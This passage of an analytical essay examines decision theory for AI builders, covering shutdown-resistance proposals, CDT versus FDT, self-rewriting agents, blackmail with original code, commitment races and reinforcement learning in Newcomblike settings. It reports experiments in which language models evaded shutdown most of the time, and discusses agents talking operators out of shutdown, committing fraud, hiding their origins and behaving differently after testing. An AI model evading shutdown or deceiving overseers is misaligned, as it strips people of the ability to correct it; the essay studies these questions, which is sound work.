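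The evidence from current systems is also open to interpretation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the models were in the middle of a harmless assigned task, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. On this reading, much of the resistance came from unclear instructions.

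Thorstad's main objection to POST is how much value the agent gives up. In one example, a run lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and the extra moves let it collect both coins. An ordinary agent tends to press the button, while a DReST agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the coins beyond the button were a thousand times more valuable. It can still score perfectly on usefulness because the measure compares it only with agents that chose the same run length. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would better match the everyday meaning of "useful", but maximising expected coins would train the agent to prefer longer runs.

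The example overstates the loss in deployment, where an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ makes long-term investments and doesn't choose at random how long to run. But part of the objection still holds. Suppose an agent is halfway through a week's work when its operators schedule a routine shutdown, unaware that they will lose the results. A neutral agent won't spend five minutes asking them to postpone it if the only benefit is a better chance of running longer.

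Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and will be better off with the money in both cases. The comparison is apt, because a neutral trading agent would take an illegal profit that made its own shutdown almost certain, since it would be better off with the money whether or not it was shut down. The best reply is that its operators can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid fraud, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted shutdown. This is a good reply if the damage before the shutdown is small.

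### Giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes removing another condition. It treats the machine as an assistant that has to learn what a person wants from the person's choices. It also allows for incomplete preferences, but in the human. People who have to choose between two answers they can't rank may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes complete preferences will conclude that they are irrational, which gives it less reason to defer to them.

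Rewarding a machine for obeying shutdown instructions doesn't guarantee that it will obey them. Suppose its utility is the value of its task plus 1,000 if it obeys. It will disobey whenever doing so would add more than 1,000 to the value of the task. A larger bonus raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, because ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains can outweigh any loss.

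Benavoli and colleagues therefore give up the Archimedean property and have the machine rank options lexicographically, first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and then, only if they tie, by how well they do on the task. No gain on the task can then make evading shutdown permissible. The machine must also prefer to shut down if told to and to stay on if not, and Benavoli and colleagues note that this is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

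One of Thornley's doubts about training an agent to dislike tampering is that the aversion might be too weak. Another is that it might be too narrow. Giving the aversion absolute priority addresses the first doubt but not the second. A machine that gives absolute priority to not rewriting its shutdown script could still talk its operator out of issuing the shutdown instruction, unless it has learned to count that as evasion.

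Absolute priority also causes trouble under uncertainty. A machine that compares options by their probability of compliance would abandon a day's work to cut the chance of missing a shutdown message from one in a billion to one in two billion, and it would do the same the next day. To get any work out of it, the designer would have to make it ignore differences in probability below some threshold, and so decide how large a risk of disobedience to accept.

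## Whether the rational act and the procedure to install are one question

A designer who gives up Completeness to keep an off switch working doesn't have to argue that rational agents have incomplete preferences, only that the machine will behave well. If designers can also judge causal dominance and dynamic consistency by the behavior they produce, a causalist and a supporter of FDT might agree about what to install and disagree only about whether the machine's acts are rational.

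### Acts, dispositions and procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows two distinctions from moral philosophy that make this possible. One concerns what a theory evaluates, which is usually acts but can also be rules, characters or dispositions (standing tendencies to act in a certain way). Some theories evaluate one of these directly and use the result to evaluate another. Rule-consequentialism, for instance, judges sets of rules by their consequences and then judges an act by whether it follows the best set, so the right act may have worse consequences than some alternative.

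The other distinction is between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Checkmate settles who has won at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and does better with rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but someone who tried to calculate this before every act might come across as using people, and so do less good than someone who simply kept promises. A person who had never heard of utilitarianism could in principle meet its criterion every time.

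MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure serves an agent best over its lifetime, then approving whatever acts that procedure produces. On that reading, he finds it odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT.

He also argues that the best procedure depends on the circumstances and on what the person asking knows. Suppose your daughter will face Newcomb's boxes after the predictor has died. If you can't see into the opaque box, you should hope she follows EDT or FDT, because that would be a sign the box is full. If you have looked inside, you should hope she follows CDT and takes both boxes.

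A builder does more than hope, however. Installing a procedure is itself an act, so the builder needs a theory for choosing it. MacAskill suggests using the same theory for everything. On his global view, the right *x* is the one that maximises expected utility, whether *x* is an act, a character or a set of rules. He prefers the causal version, Global CDT, which we can write as

$$x^* = \underset{x \in X}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$$

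where *X* can be the acts open to an agent or the dispositions that someone could give it. The two readings of *X* often lead to different verdicts.

| Case | Best act when the time comes | Best disposition to install before the forecast or the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | Pay the driver |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defect | Cooperate |
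| Bomb | Pay $100 for Right | Take Left |

In the desert, for example, installing a disposition to pay makes the hitchhiker much more likely to survive, while paying in the city achieves nothing. MacAskill can accept both claims because one is about the disposition and the other is about the act. He would say that the hitchhiker who pays acts irrationally, out of a disposition it was rational to have.

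### Rational irrationality

The idea is older than FDT. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called it "rational irrationality" and illustrated it with an armed robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Refusing is dangerous, but so is opening it, because the robber may then kill the witnesses. So the man swallows a drug that makes him briefly mad. He begs the robber to keep torturing him, and because threats no longer work, the robber has little reason to stay. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is irrational.

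Another of Parfit's cases is closer to Bomb. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and has become someone who always carries out threats, which lets him make the other his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since it would be pointless to threaten such a person. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die.

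Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but not to refuse to hand over the coconut. Someone who takes Left in Bomb is in much the same position, because they adopted a policy that nearly always works out well and then met the rare case in which it is fatal.

Parfit also denies that it counts against a theory of rationality if people who accept it would do better to believe a different one. He calls such a theory self-effacing. We may hope that the best theory would recommend believing it, but nothing guarantees this. Causalists can use this reply when Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT agents would rewrite themselves, though it doesn't answer the practical argument for self-endorsement.

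The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view, that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in your interests to have. On this view, keeping a promise that is bad for you is rational if being trustworthy is good for you overall. Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that the ordinary theory of self-interest and Gauthier's version recommend acquiring the same dispositions. They differ only on whether acting on those dispositions is rational.

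The question can matter in practice to a builder because Gauthier had trouble saying when a disposition has to be beneficial for acting on it to be rational. At first he thought it was enough that you had good reason to expect a benefit when you acquired it. On that view, it is rational to die rather than give up the coconut. He then required that you still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. Parfit replied with a threat-ignorer whose disposition had already saved his life once. His life has gone better because of it, so Gauthier would still have him refuse to give up the coconut, even though a rescue party has just landed and he would soon be free.

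Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition is good for you now. This gives the sensible answer about the coconut, but it no longer supports keeping promises. If you could gain by secretly breaking a promise, it would be better for you to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. For an agent that can change its dispositions at will, judging dispositions moment by moment is much the same as judging acts.

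Gauthier also doubted that people can acquire a disposition while believing that it would be irrational to act on it. A government that thinks nuclear retaliation pointless may be unable to form a real intention to retaliate. Parfit replied that there are exceptions, such as the man who takes the drug, though people may need drastic methods like drugs or hypnosis. Installing a disposition is easier for builders, because they can write a rule into a program without also giving it the belief that the rule is rational.

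### Whether the dispute is about words

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks much of the dispute between philosophers and supporters of updateless choice is semantic. He limits this claim to updatelessness, and thinks people on all sides of the dispute between CDT and EDT are simply uncertain.

According to Christiano, philosophers are asking what "right" means, while people who build AI systems are asking how a machine should decide. On the second question, he thinks everyone should agree on something closer to updateless choice. Causal decision theorists would not recommend building a machine that follows their theory, because building one has bad consequences. Most would also accept that they should become a different kind of decision-maker if they could.

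That was partly a prediction about how the argument would go, since Christiano added that philosophers don't think much about the question. Some people who lean towards CDT say they wouldn't build a system that always follows it. But Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what the agent wants, and Cohen has defended building a CDT agent whose goals are aligned with ours. Christiano also allows that part of the dispute is factual. He is open to the idea that, at the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker, he might exist only in the mind of someone reasoning about him.

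Christiano draws a practical rule from this that doesn't require settling what "rational" means. The rule is to count both the direct consequences of your act and the consequences of other people having believed you would act that way. If you were tempted to reveal a secret, for instance, you would consider that nobody would have told it to you if they had expected you to reveal it. He treats the rule as a first approximation and says it has held up better under detailed analysis than he expected.

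Bentham's Bulldog separates the two questions even more sharply. In the 2026 essay against FDT, the blogger says that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, and that how to program an AI is an interesting but different subject. The blogger adds that people who care only about programming shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than the philosophers'.

One reader replied that this wins the argument by definition. The blogger's objection has some force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who present FDT as an account of rational choice, but defining the subject doesn't settle what a builder should install. If decision theory isn't about programming, then the blogger's argument that taking Left in Bomb is irrational doesn't show that a builder should avoid installing a procedure that takes Left. Likewise, the higher average winnings of FDT agents don't show that their acts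 are rational.

Others reject the separation. Soares and Fallenstein looked for one idealised procedure that artificial systems could approximate, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that people should be clear about what good decision-making is before they delegate decisions to artificial agents. Some defenders of FDT add that the standard for a good decision can't depend on what the decision-maker is made of, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator.

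This is a good argument against having separate theories for humans and machines, but MacAskill's distinction doesn't require them. A human can also have a disposition that is good to have and a reason, at a given moment, to act against it. The calculator comparison leaves this out, because nobody normally benefits from a calculator that gives wrong answers. Supporters of FDT still have to explain how a predictor differs from the billionaire who rewards people for a false belief.

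### FDT as a theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) tries to reconcile philosophers with supporters of FDT, many of whom write on the online forum LessWrong, by suggesting that the supporters stop calling FDT a decision theory. On this reading, decision theorists study which choices are rational, and commitment theorists study how we should bind our future selves to be irrational.

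The argument starts from a case of blackmail in which a near-perfect predictor knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat has a small downside for her, so she makes it only if she expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that if you could force yourself beforehand not to pay, you should, because she would then probably never make the threat. But once she has made it, paying leaves you better off than refusing, as with the blackmailers in earlier sections.

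Many situations have this structure, and nobody can foresee them all. Schmied therefore proposes a single "great commitment", made now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it refuses to pay the blackmailer and pays the driver in the desert. They act as an FDT agent would, without having to believe that a choice can affect the past or that the locally worse act is rational. Schmied thinks this is a larger-scale version of an ordinary human ability, like deciding at night to get up early and then doing so despite not feeling like it.

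The essay retells Bomb to show what this would be like. In this version, taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes a few hours to clean up, instead of costing you $100. You see the live bomb in Left, panic, and work out that your earlier self would have accepted a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to avoid the cleaning. You reach for Right anyway but can't take it. After an hour of pacing, you take Left out of loyalty to your past self.

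The story makes it easier to imagine a person taking Left, but it doesn't make Left look like a good choice, and Schmied doesn't say it should. In one reader's alternative ending, you realise that the predictor knows you better than you know yourself, and that she put the bomb there because your commitment was weaker than you thought. So you take Right and clean up the glitter as a penance.

That ending fits the numbers better. With a predictor this good, nearly everyone who sees a bomb will take Right. Schmied agrees that it is an empirical question whether a person could keep the commitment when their life was at stake. Builders face the same question, because a system that follows a rule when little is at stake may break it when following it requires a large sacrifice.

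### What the separation leaves unsettled

Wei Dai, who worked on a relative of FDT, also dislikes the compromise. In the comments beneath *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he objects that "rational" is one of our words for what we should do. Until we have ruled out a theory on which we always do what is rational, he doesn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational. Schmied answers that rationality may have two sides, one about decisions and one about commitments.

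The commitment reading also doesn't explain why you should keep the commitment once you are looking at the bomb. Schmied, who supports FDT, accepts that its supporters need to explain this. The essay is presented as a way to start the conversation, and *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series it belongs to, argues that the full view makes no sense without claims about what is real.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that you are obliged to follow your earlier plans. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which "you" are not a single decision-maker across different times, so you have no more reason to honour your past self's plans than somebody else's. A builder can accept this, because a machine doesn't need a reason to follow its earlier plans if its builder has made it follow them.

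For a builder, it matters more that the great commitment has no clear date. Schmied says we can work out later what it means for something to have been good to commit to. One reader suggested imagining you made the commitment at any time before you learned you would face the problem. In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, this means before the researcher's message arrived, but not necessarily before any scandal, because you didn't know whether there was one. This works for problems with a clear beginning. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that set aside much more of its knowledge might no longer have reason to think its own values are common, and so might give more weight to other values. The date an agent chooses for the commitment can therefore change what it does.

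The date also matters under Global CDT, because a causal builder counts only what the installation will cause. Suppose that a predictor forecast last week which procedure a company would ship this week, and put a million dollars in the opaque box if she expected the system to take one box. The builder is now facing Newcomb's problem. A causal builder reasons that the box is already full or empty and ships a system that takes both. An evidential builder ships a system that takes one, and so does an FDT builder if the forecast depended on the builder's own decision procedure. They disagree about what to install, so Christiano's semantic account doesn't cover this case. (He did treat the dispute between CDT and EDT as a separate one.)

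Schmied thinks humans can ignore this difficulty because nobody has predicted them closely enough before they commit. Machines are more exposed, since someone who has studied a company's earlier models might predict how it will build the next one.

Schmied's own objection to MacAskill's view uses the counterfactual mugging, in which an agent that wins a coin toss gets a prize only if a predictor forecast that it would pay $100 if it lost. Global CDT handles the ordinary version well enough, because a builder can install a disposition to pay before the forecast and the toss.

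The "coin" could instead be a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. The winning outcome may then never have been possible, even though the builder thought it might be. A builder who hasn't worked out the digit will still install the disposition to pay, but one who knows that the agent will lose will install a refusal, because the disposition to pay would cost $100 and bring in nothing. Schmied thinks that the informed builder makes a mistake, and that any view on which we evaluate dispositions using everything we now know will lead to it.

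MacAskill could answer that the informed builder has avoided wasting $100. Calling this a mistake assumes that the builder should set aside a known fact, which is the point in dispute. But the two answers lead to different machines. Evaluating procedures by what we now know makes the one we install depend on how much arithmetic we did first, while evaluating them updatelessly requires us to choose which known facts to ignore.

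## Whether a causal agent would repair itself

According to Christiano, causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building a machine that follows CDT, and a CDT agent that could edit its own code would stop following it. If the agent also removed all its weaknesses, the builder's first choice of procedure would matter much less. A builder who couldn't settle which procedure is best could install a reasonable one and let the machine improve it. Soares and Fallenstein reject this shortcut because the agent would use CDT to decide which changes are improvements.

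### What the agent turns into

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on Arbital (an explanatory website that Yudkowsky contributed to), illustrates the problem with a CDT agent that will face Newcomb's boxes one morning. At 7am, before it faces the boxes, the agent gains the ability to rewrite itself. The predictor makes her forecast at 9am, using a scan of the agent that she takes at either 6am or 8am.

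If she scans at 8am, she will see the rewritten program. The rewrite affects her forecast, so the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and instructs itself to take one box.

If the predictor scanned the agent at 6am, nothing the agent does at 7am can change what she saw. It therefore reasons as it would in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and writes itself an instruction to take both boxes. But a good predictor can foresee at 6am what the agent will write at 7am, so she usually leaves the opaque box empty.

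| Time of the scan | Instruction the agent writes at 7am | Its average winnings | An FDT agent's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6am | Take both boxes | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 8am | Take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The agent writes an exception for the early scan because, by CDT's standard, the exception gains it an extra $1,000. It knows that the predictor has probably foreseen the exception, and that a simple rule to take one box would be shorter. But its rewrite can't cause the forecast, so it doesn't count the predictor's foresight against the exception. An FDT agent would, because it would treat its rewrite as tied to the forecast even without a causal link.

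The rewritten agent is called Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any agents it creates will have the same dividing line. If it rewrites itself again at noon, the line stays at 7am, because the 7am agent has already decided what all its later versions should do. Son-of-CDT therefore satisfies self-endorsement, although it still loses to predictors who scanned it before 7am.

It treats copies in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with a copy made after 7am and defects against one made at 6am, even though the earlier copy will make the same change to itself when it gets the chance.

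A forecast counts as early if it does not depend causally on the rewrite, and the time of day is only a convenient stand-in for this. A predictor who starts work at noon from a backup of the 6am code is therefore early, and so is a twin so far away that no signal from the rewrite can reach it.

EDT agents would also rewrite themselves, but probably into something different from what causal agents would become. One commenter in a later discussion therefore compared decision theories to values, since agents with different values need not come to agree just because they are intelligent. Another compared them to prior probabilities. Evidence can bring agents with many different priors to agree, but it can't persuade an agent of a possibility to which it initially gave zero probability. On either comparison, the decision theory the builder installs still affects which one the system ends up with.

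### Blackmail with the original code

Even if a rewritten agent does badly only in problems that began before its rewrite, those problems need not be few, because anyone who has the agent's original code can start one at any time. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call Retro Blackmail.

A researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before they decide whether to release the virus, the system can install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands.

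A system that would install the patch is safe, because the researcher can work out from the original code that it will do so. A CDT agent won't install it. It reasons that the researcher's forecast concerns another instance of the original program, whose choice about the patch is independent of its own. Let *r* be the probability it gives to that instance declining the patch. If the instance declines, the virus is coming anyway, and the agent will lose $150 million with the patch or $100 million without it. The patch therefore has an expected cost of

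$$r \times (\$150\text{ million} - \$100\text{ million}) = r \times \$50\text{ million}$$

and no expected benefit. If *r* is 1, the agent would pay $49 million to avoid having the patch. It then receives the threat and pays the $100 million too. Choosing among whole policies wouldn't save it, because the agent would still treat the researcher's forecast as independent of the policy it chose.

Companies keep the code of the systems they ship, their employees can copy it, and some companies publish their models, so an agent that rewrites itself can't delete everyone else's records of its earlier version.

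### The ultimatum game

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen doubted that these weaknesses would matter. In a 2018 Facebook discussion, he said an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would have a more than 99% chance of securing a good future for humanity. He knew the agent would soon stop following CDT, but if it handed power to a successor, he would trust the successor too. He agreed with MIRI about nearly everything else, but thought the effort spent on decision theory would do more good if spent on other alignment problems.

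Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose a CDT agent makes a proposal to an FDT agent that predictably refuses anything below $9.99. (Yudkowsky spoke of "logical decision theory", the family that includes FDT.) The CDT agent offers $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than getting nothing. When the roles are reversed, the CDT agent accepts one cent for the same reason, and the FDT agent, knowing this, offers no more.

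A CDT agent that foresees this could build a successor that never lets its opponent have more than $5. Yudkowsky argued that it wouldn't build one, because it thinks the opponent has already chosen its demand, regardless of what the successor is like.

| Successor | If the opponent will accept $5 | If the opponent refuses anything below $9.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives up more than $5 | $5 | $0 |
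| Gives the opponent what it demands | $5 | $0.01 |

The successor that gives in does at least as well in both columns, so the CDT agent builds that one. The opponent has simulated this reasoning, so it demands $9.99. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents and the agents they build lose every contest of this kind.

Cohen asked whether the agent could protect itself before any rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because a later FDT agent would ignore the attempt and go on refusing. His answer assumes that the opponent bases its demand on how the original CDT agent reasoned, not on the successor it meets. If the opponent examined the successor and set its demand accordingly, building a stubborn successor would cause a better offer, so CDT would recommend building one.

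Even a small chance of meeting such an opponent makes a stubborn successor the better choice. Let *s* be the agent's probability that the opponent will respond to the successor's actual policy. A stubborn successor then gets $5 × *s* on average, while one that gives in gets $0.01 from either kind of opponent. Stubbornness is better if *s* is above 0.2%. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the agent is almost certain that opponents will respond to the CDT agent that created the successor.

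Cohen pressed a similar point by asking which agents count as descendants. Human causal decision theorists already exist, so the term can't cover every agent that comes after a CDT agent. Cohen asked whether later FDT agents would offer one cent to an FDT system whose human creator had an ancestor who believed in CDT. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, which CDT agents tend to converge on. Cohen wasn't convinced, because a CDT agent will build whatever kind of agent it expects its successor's opponents to treat fairly.

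Linda Linsefors objected that the opponent would need to know the successor's history. The successor could hide it, pretend that it had always followed something like FDT, or leave the opponent unsure. In an older discussion, one commenter suggested that a powerful enough AI might deduce the laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe, then simulate everything up to when someone built the CDT agent. Another replied that quantum events seem to be truly random, which would prevent this. Linsefors's objection is strong against distant opponents but weaker against a rival company that has a copy of the original code. A builder might also not want a system that benefits from lying about its origins.

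Cohen's other defence was that the first superintelligent system would prevent anyone from building anything that could challenge it. He admitted that relying on this would concede a good deal. The defence avoids the ultimatum game by assuming there will be no other player, but several companies are building advanced systems at the same time.

Yudkowsky thought the first very capable system should do a limited task that would stop someone else's unaligned system from destroying the world three months later. He also conceded that CDT could plausibly serve for that, so long as the system thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every domain, and couldn't freely modify itself. He still wanted its builders to understand the alternatives, just as he would have more trust in a programmer who chose a simple sorting method if the programmer also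 understood the harder one.

Yudkowsky thinks CDT is tolerable, but only in a system that can't repair itself. This undercuts the hope that a builder could install CDT because the system would repair itself.

### Whether FDT agents endorse themselves

FDT's simpler form fails the same test. Suppose a deterministic agent and its copy play a prisoner's dilemma in which a coin toss makes one the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns its own role, and they can't communicate. The inmate gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if it defects alone and 0 if it cooperates alone. The guard's payoffs are each one higher.

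The agent varies its procedure's output for one observation in the formula that opens Yudkowsky and Soares's case for FDT. An agent that has learned it is the guard therefore asks what would follow if the procedure gave a different answer to "you are the guard". The answer to "you are the inmate" stays fixed because it is a separate output. Defecting then gains the guard 1 whatever the inmate does, and the inmate reasons the same way, so both defect.

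Before the coin toss, the agent can compare whole policies, knowing that its copy will follow the same one.

| Policy | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Defect in both roles | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The agent would rather be one that cooperates in both roles, so if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would stop using the simpler form of FDT. The formula intervenes directly on the answer for one observation, which cuts that answer's links to whatever produces it. Varying one answer therefore doesn't vary the other, even if both come from a shared computation.

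The fix is to intervene on the whole policy instead, so that the agent compares the four rows of the table and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares already prefer this version. When a reader pointed this out, the critic who raised the guard and inmate case accepted the correction. Wei Dai had earlier found a similar fault in his first version of updateless decision theory and made the same change.

The difference matters for deployed systems because copies of a model rarely see exactly the same thing. One copy might write a program while another reviews it. Agents using the simpler form can coordinate only with copies that have made the same observations, while policy-based agents can coordinate across roles. A builder who uses one copy to guard against another therefore has a reason to prefer the simpler form, even though it fails the test.

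### Commitment races

The policy-based version also has trouble when it meets another agent like itself. In the ultimatum game, an FDT agent can take $9.99 from a CDT agent by being known to refuse any smaller share. But if two FDT agents both adopt this policy, neither gets anything. Arbital compares the ideal bargaining position to being a rock with a demand written on it.

The general problem is known as a commitment race. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. In Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

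Committing first means committing before learning what the other agents have done, even if they acted earlier. An agent has to take account of any commitment it knows about when it chooses, and the longer it thinks about the other agents, the more likely it is to discover one. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

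Kokotajlo worries about two AI systems that both commit early to punishing bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they have to divide $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have got, gives the first about $67 and the second about $33. If the first system is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they will demand about $117 in total. Each will think its own demand is fair, and each will be bound to punish the other.

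One objection is that intelligent systems would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they may be pressured to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people seldom fight to the death over threats. But a program can bind itself by changing its code, while few people can bind themselves with a promise, and it may be able to make threats so devastating that its reputation doesn't matter. *The Commitment Races problem* is openly tentative about how serious these races are.

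Arbital suggests a way for agents that disagree slightly to avoid disaster. Suppose an agent thinks $5 is its fair share of $10. It accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

$$p = \left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{1.01}$$

The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer gets 0.83 × $6 = $4.98 on average, slightly less than it would have got by offering $5. The proposer therefore has no reason to offer less than the fair amount. An honest disagreement about what is fair costs little, because an offer of $4.90 still succeeds 98% of the time. Nobody has derived this rule from first principles, and it doesn't include a way to work out what is fair.

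Other proposals are also incomplete. One makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each agent confirms or withdraws it in light of what the others have done, but this can start new races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent system could refuse to simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

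Wei Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky is more hopeful but agrees that the problem has a basic difficulty he doesn't know how to resolve. Kokotajlo suspects that no simple procedure in the same family as CDT, EDT or updateless choice handles these situations well, and that a wise person might do better than any of them. He still expects capable AI systems to manage at least as well as humans do.

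Commitment races weaken Yudkowsky's argument from the ultimatum game, because demanding $9.99 works only if the opponent gives in. But they don't favor CDT, since a CDT agent that rewrites itself also has reason to commit before its rivals do, and it gives in to any commitment it thinks it is too late to influence.

### Leaving the question to the AI

An agent that evaluates possible rewrites of itself strictly by CDT would adopt Son-of-CDT. A capable AI system might instead think about decision theory as a philosopher does, and change its mind because of an argument. People give up CDT in this way without first calculating that the change will benefit them. A system that could do the same might move further from CDT than Son-of-CDT does.

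Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he distrusted any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its builders can't answer. He argued that such questions are hard because we don't know which procedure would give the right answer, and that if we did, we could probably work out the answer ourselves with very little computing power. Wei Dai, by contrast, thinks an AI would ideally solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy.

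He also thinks there is a serious risk that the AI would do the philosophy badly. He is less worried about it choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT than about a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long before bargaining with it. If the other agent foresees this, it has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour, knowing that the AI will discover the commitment and have to respond to it. An AI trying to work out how to bargain might well start by studying its rivals in detail, and so make this mistake before it had learned enough to recognise it.

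## Which conditions trained systems meet

Companies train models by rewarding some outputs more than others, not by programming in a decision theory such as CDT or FDT, so a model picks up a way of choosing that nobody specified. An AI that worked out decision theory for itself would start from the habits of choice it learned in training. Builders therefore need to know which conditions training produces by default.

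### Learning the value of each act

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat acts that paid well. A value-based learner does this by keeping an estimate *Q*(*a*) of the reward for each act *a*. When it tries the act and receives a reward *r*, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha r$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. The learner mostly picks the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the others.

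Reinforcement learning works well when the reward depends only on what the learner does. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied environments where the reward also depends on the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each act. In their example, a company tests careful driving in its self-driving cars on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, so they treat the cars the same every day, and careful driving looks good. Once all the cars drive carefully all the time, people learn that they can cut in front of them, and the cars' journeys take much longer than the test suggested.

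In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner will take only the opaque box, and she puts 10 in it with that probability. Taking only the opaque box then yields 10*p* on average, and taking both yields 10*p* + 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | Average reward overall |
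|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever *p* is, a learner that tries both acts finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more. As it takes both boxes more often, *p* falls, and so does the reward for each act. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one.

The general result covers any learner whose estimates become accurate and which comes to pick only the acts with the highest estimates. If it settles on a policy π, then

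$$\pi(a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a) \geq q_\pi(b) \quad \text{for every available act } b$$

where *q*<sub>π</sub>(*a*) is the average reward for *a* under that policy. If some other act paid better under π, the learner would find out and move away. This is ratifiability, with the policy in the role of the decision. The result depends on the learner continuing to try every act. One that stops exploring can settle on one box simply because it never finds out what two would pay.

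A learner may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary smoothly with the policy, but in *Death in Damascus* that policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimate can't do this, so its policy keeps changing. A "softmax" learner can, because it picks acts with higher estimates more often without always picking the highest. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is both ratifiable and optimal, and simulated softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-act problem in which even softmax learners almost surely never settle. Such a system would be hard to test, because its behaviour might change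 after the test.

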